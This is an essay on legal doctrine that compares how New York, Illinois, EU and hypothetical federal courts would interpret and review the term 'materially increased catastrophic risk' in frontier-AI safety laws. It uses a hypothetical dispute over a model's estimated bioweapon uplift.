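Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the form for reporting a critical safety incident must include a question about why the event qualifies as one. After a few years, the New York office may also have a collection of developers' explanations of "materially increased catastrophic risk" to use as evidence. Cal OES asks for the same explanation, but only the New York office can use the answers to write a binding rule on what the term means.

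*Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) limits the office's power. In that case, New York's highest court struck down a state health council's ban on smoking in many public places. The council had adopted the ban after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on one, and the court held that this policy choice belonged to the legislature. Legislators removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, so a developer would cite *Boreali* against any regulation that restored it. A regulation explaining which risks developers must report would be much less vulnerable to that challenge.

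Illinois courts also interpret statutes for themselves, but they give "substantial weight and deference" to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law it administers. Still, in *Hadley v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2007), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the prison department's narrow definition of "indigent", which had made some very poor prisoners pay for medical visits.

Illinois's emergency management agency administers the state's AI law in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. BillTrack50's summary of the law lists issuing guidance among the agency's tasks. This guidance could carry more weight than similar guidance in California, because the Illinois legislature asked for it and Illinois courts are more deferential. But if the attorney general, who alone enforces the law, sued a developer based on a broader reading than the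 one in the guidance, the developer would be the one asking the judge to defer to the agency.

### How EU courts review the Commission

In the EU, the Court of Justice is the final authority on what "systemic risk" means, and the Commission's interpretation does not bind it. A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, which considers both facts and law. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

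EU judges are more restrained when the Commission has made a complex technical assessment. They usually overturn it only for a manifest error, a mistake serious enough to make the assessment implausible. They check the Commission's procedure more strictly. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university imported a Japanese electron microscope, and the Commission refused to exempt it from customs duty because it thought European companies made an equivalent. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, partly because the experts who advised the Commission lacked the necessary technical knowledge. A provider could make the same argument if the Commission judged a model's ability to help with biological weapons without consulting anyone who understood biology.

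In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice explained how judges should review predictions. The Commission had blocked a merger between two packaging companies because it expected the merged company to use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for plastic-bottling machines. The court said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. It ruled against the Commission, and considered good evidence particularly important when a prediction depends on a long chain of cause and effect, as the Commission's did. Predictions about AI catastrophes also depend on such chains.

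The judges have more power over fines. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a provider of a general-purpose model. An appeal can therefore lead to a larger fine. In a 2007 case about a vitamin cartel, the EU's lower court slightly increased the fine on the chemical company BASF. For other measures, such as an order to withdraw a model, the judges can annul the Commission's decision but cannot replace it with a milder one.

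### One dispute under four systems

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help novices make a biological weapon. With the model's help, 4 of 50 novices complete a difficult step in a safe simulation, and without it none do. The developer estimates a 1-in-20,000 chance that, over the next year, the model will materially contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Government experts study the same results and put the chance at 1 in 500. The developer releases the model and states publicly that it poses no catastrophic risk.

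The two sides disagree about how likely the attack is, which is a question of fact. They may also disagree about how likely an attack must be before the risk is "material", which is a question of law. "Foreseeable" is less of a problem, because the company's own tests showed the danger. The legal threshold determines whether the factual dispute matters. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the government is right on either estimate. If it is 1 in 100, the company is right. If it is 1 in 1,000, the answer depends on whose experts are correct.

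In California, the attorney general would sue over the company's statement, and a judge would decide what "material" means without a regulation to follow. The judge would probably weigh the likelihood of the attack against its severity, as courts do in securities cases, rather than choose a number. The state would then have to prove its estimate, or at least one high enough to be material, on the balance of the evidence. The judge would not have to defer to the state's experts. An appeals court would interpret the law afresh but would accept the trial court's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them.

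Even if the state won on both points, the company could still rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That would be easier if experts really disagreed, and much harder if the company's own scientists had estimated the risk at 1 in 600 in an email.

In New York, much would depend on whether the new office had made a rule. Suppose it had made one that treated any yearly risk of at least 1 in 10,000 as material. The company could argue that the office had no power to make the rule or no rational basis for choosing that number. The office would not have to prove that 1 in 10,000 was better than 1 in 8,000, but it would have to give sensible reasons for setting the threshold in that region. If the rule survived, it would settle the legal question, and the two estimates would fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The trial would then be about the test results, and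 the attorney general would still have to prove the higher estimate.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health and security, though the Act does not use the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". Suppose the Commission adopted the 1-in-500 estimate, ordered the company to add safeguards and fined it €40 million when it refused. The EU courts would decide for themselves whether the danger met the legal definition, but they would not choose between the two estimates. The company would lose if it only offered a different calculation, but it could win by showing that the Commission had ignored half the test data. Even if the Commission's assessment was sound, the judges could reduce the fine.

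Suppose Congress had enacted California's definition and let a federal agency block the release of any model that posed a catastrophic risk. If the agency blocked this model, a federal judge would decide independently what "material" means, giving the agency's view *Skidmore* respect, unless Congress had told the agency to define the word. The judge would accept the 1-in-500 estimate if the agency had considered the evidence and explained its reasoning.

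The agency would lose that advantage if it sought a penalty instead. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a defendant in a federal suit for civil penalties has a right to a jury trial on liability. The agency's scientists would be witnesses, and the jury could believe the company's scientists instead. The agency might not avoid a jury by imposing the fine itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not use its in-house judges to impose penalties for fraud, and a penalty for misleading statements about AI risk looks very similar.

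| | What does the legal term cover? | How likely is the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| California, suit for a penalty | The court decides, with no regulation to apply | The state must prove its estimate |
| New York, suit for a penalty | A valid regulation would settle it; otherwise the court decides, perhaps with some deference | The state must prove its estimate |
| EU, order and fine | The EU courts decide | The Commission's estimate stands unless it made a manifest error or did not examine the evidence properly |
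| Hypothetical federal law, order blocking a release | The court decides, unless Congress delegated the definition | The agency's estimate stands if it is reasonable and explained |
| Hypothetical federal law, suit for a penalty | The same as for an order | The government must prove its estimate, usually to a jury |

The government's estimate is the same in every row, but it is much harder to defeat when an agency has based a decision on it than when a state's lawyers present it at trial. The choice between issuing an order and suing for a penalty could affect the outcome more than anything in *Loper Bright*.

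### Should judges decide technical AI terms?

In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan included AI among the subjects on which she expected judges to take control, asking "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She argued that Congress knows it will leave gaps in regulatory laws and would usually prefer experts to fill them. She added that agencies answer to an elected president, while judges do not answer to voters.

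Adrian Vermeule argued in *Judging under Uncertainty* (2006) that judges should leave ambiguous statutes to agencies because judges are generalists with little time and information. Peter Strauss pointed out in a 1987 article that the Supreme Court can review only a small share of lower-court decisions, so deference to one national agency helps keep federal law uniform. The state AI laws lack that benefit. California, New York and Illinois share a definition but have separate highest courts and agencies, which could each read "material" differently.

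The majority in *Loper Bright* answered that agencies have no special skill in resolving statutory ambiguities and that courts have always handled technical cases with the help of evidence and argument. Philip Hamburger's *Chevron Bias* (2016) objects that when the government is a party to a case, a judge who defers to its reading of the law favours one side. This is most troubling in a penalty case, where a company could have to pay because a judge accepted the government's interpretation without fully agreeing with it.

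Some evidence suggests that deference affects who wins. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) covers more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won about 77 per cent of the time when judges applied *Chevron*, 56 per cent under *Skidmore* and 39 per cent when judges gave no deference. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because agencies were more likely to get *Chevron* deference for formal rules, which they had prepared with more care, and because some judges may have chosen the test that suited the result they wanted. The Congressional Research Service expects that judges may now rely more on *Skidmore* or find more often that Congress delegated a choice to the agency, which would reduce the effect of ending *Chevron* deference.

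Expertise matters less for interpreting "catastrophic risk" than for interpreting a phrase like "deceptive techniques". Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, but their training does not equip them to judge whether society should treat a 1-in-10,000 chance as material. That decision is about how much danger is acceptable, and it belongs with elected legislators or officials who answer to them. Kagan has the better argument on phrases like "deceptive techniques", because a judge who does not understand how models behave could easily confuse a malfunction with an attempt to mislead.

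### Drafting choices that would change the result

Legislators can settle many of these questions in advance. For example, they can state in the definition that an agency decides what "material" means. A federal clause of this kind would need to include a principle to guide the agency, but that requirement is easy to meet. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets a regulator decide how much to collect from telephone companies to subsidise phone and internet service. A definition that already includes the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion gives an agency plenty of guidance.

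Legislators who do not trust an agency could put a probability in the statute. This would simplify the legal question, but lawyers would then fight over whether a risk was 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 11,000, when nobody can measure it that precisely. It might be better to base the duty on something observable, for example by treating a risk as material if a model gives novices a specified amount of help in a standard test. Developers could check that before release, although the test would soon need updating.

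California's procedure for updating SB 53's definitions is weak because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which must pass a bill to make them. The department reviews the definitions each year, though it need not cover "catastrophic risk", and takes account of international standards and advice from academics, industry and the open-source community, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). ARI, the advocacy group that opposed SB 53 as a federal model, argues that a federal law should instead let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

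A legislature can also decide who has to prove what. It could let an agency issue orders after a hearing and tell courts to accept the agency's factual findings when substantial evidence supports them. A developer challenging an order would then have to show that the agency had been unreasonable. Under California's current system, the attorney general has to prove every disputed fact in court. If legislators adopt the shutdown power that state agencies proposed in November 2026, this choice will be among the most important in the bill. A judge who had to hear all the experts before a shutdown could begin might take months to decide, so an emergency power would probably need to let officials act first and defend their findings afterwards.

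Congress could restore *Chevron* for a single law by telling judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of it. The Congressional Research Service lists writing *Chevron* into legislation as an option for Congress. Such deference would give an AI agency more freedom to respond to new kinds of model, but it would also let each administration adopt a different reading, as happened with FSOC's guidance. A developer planning a model two years ahead would have reason to prefer a definition that only legislators can change.
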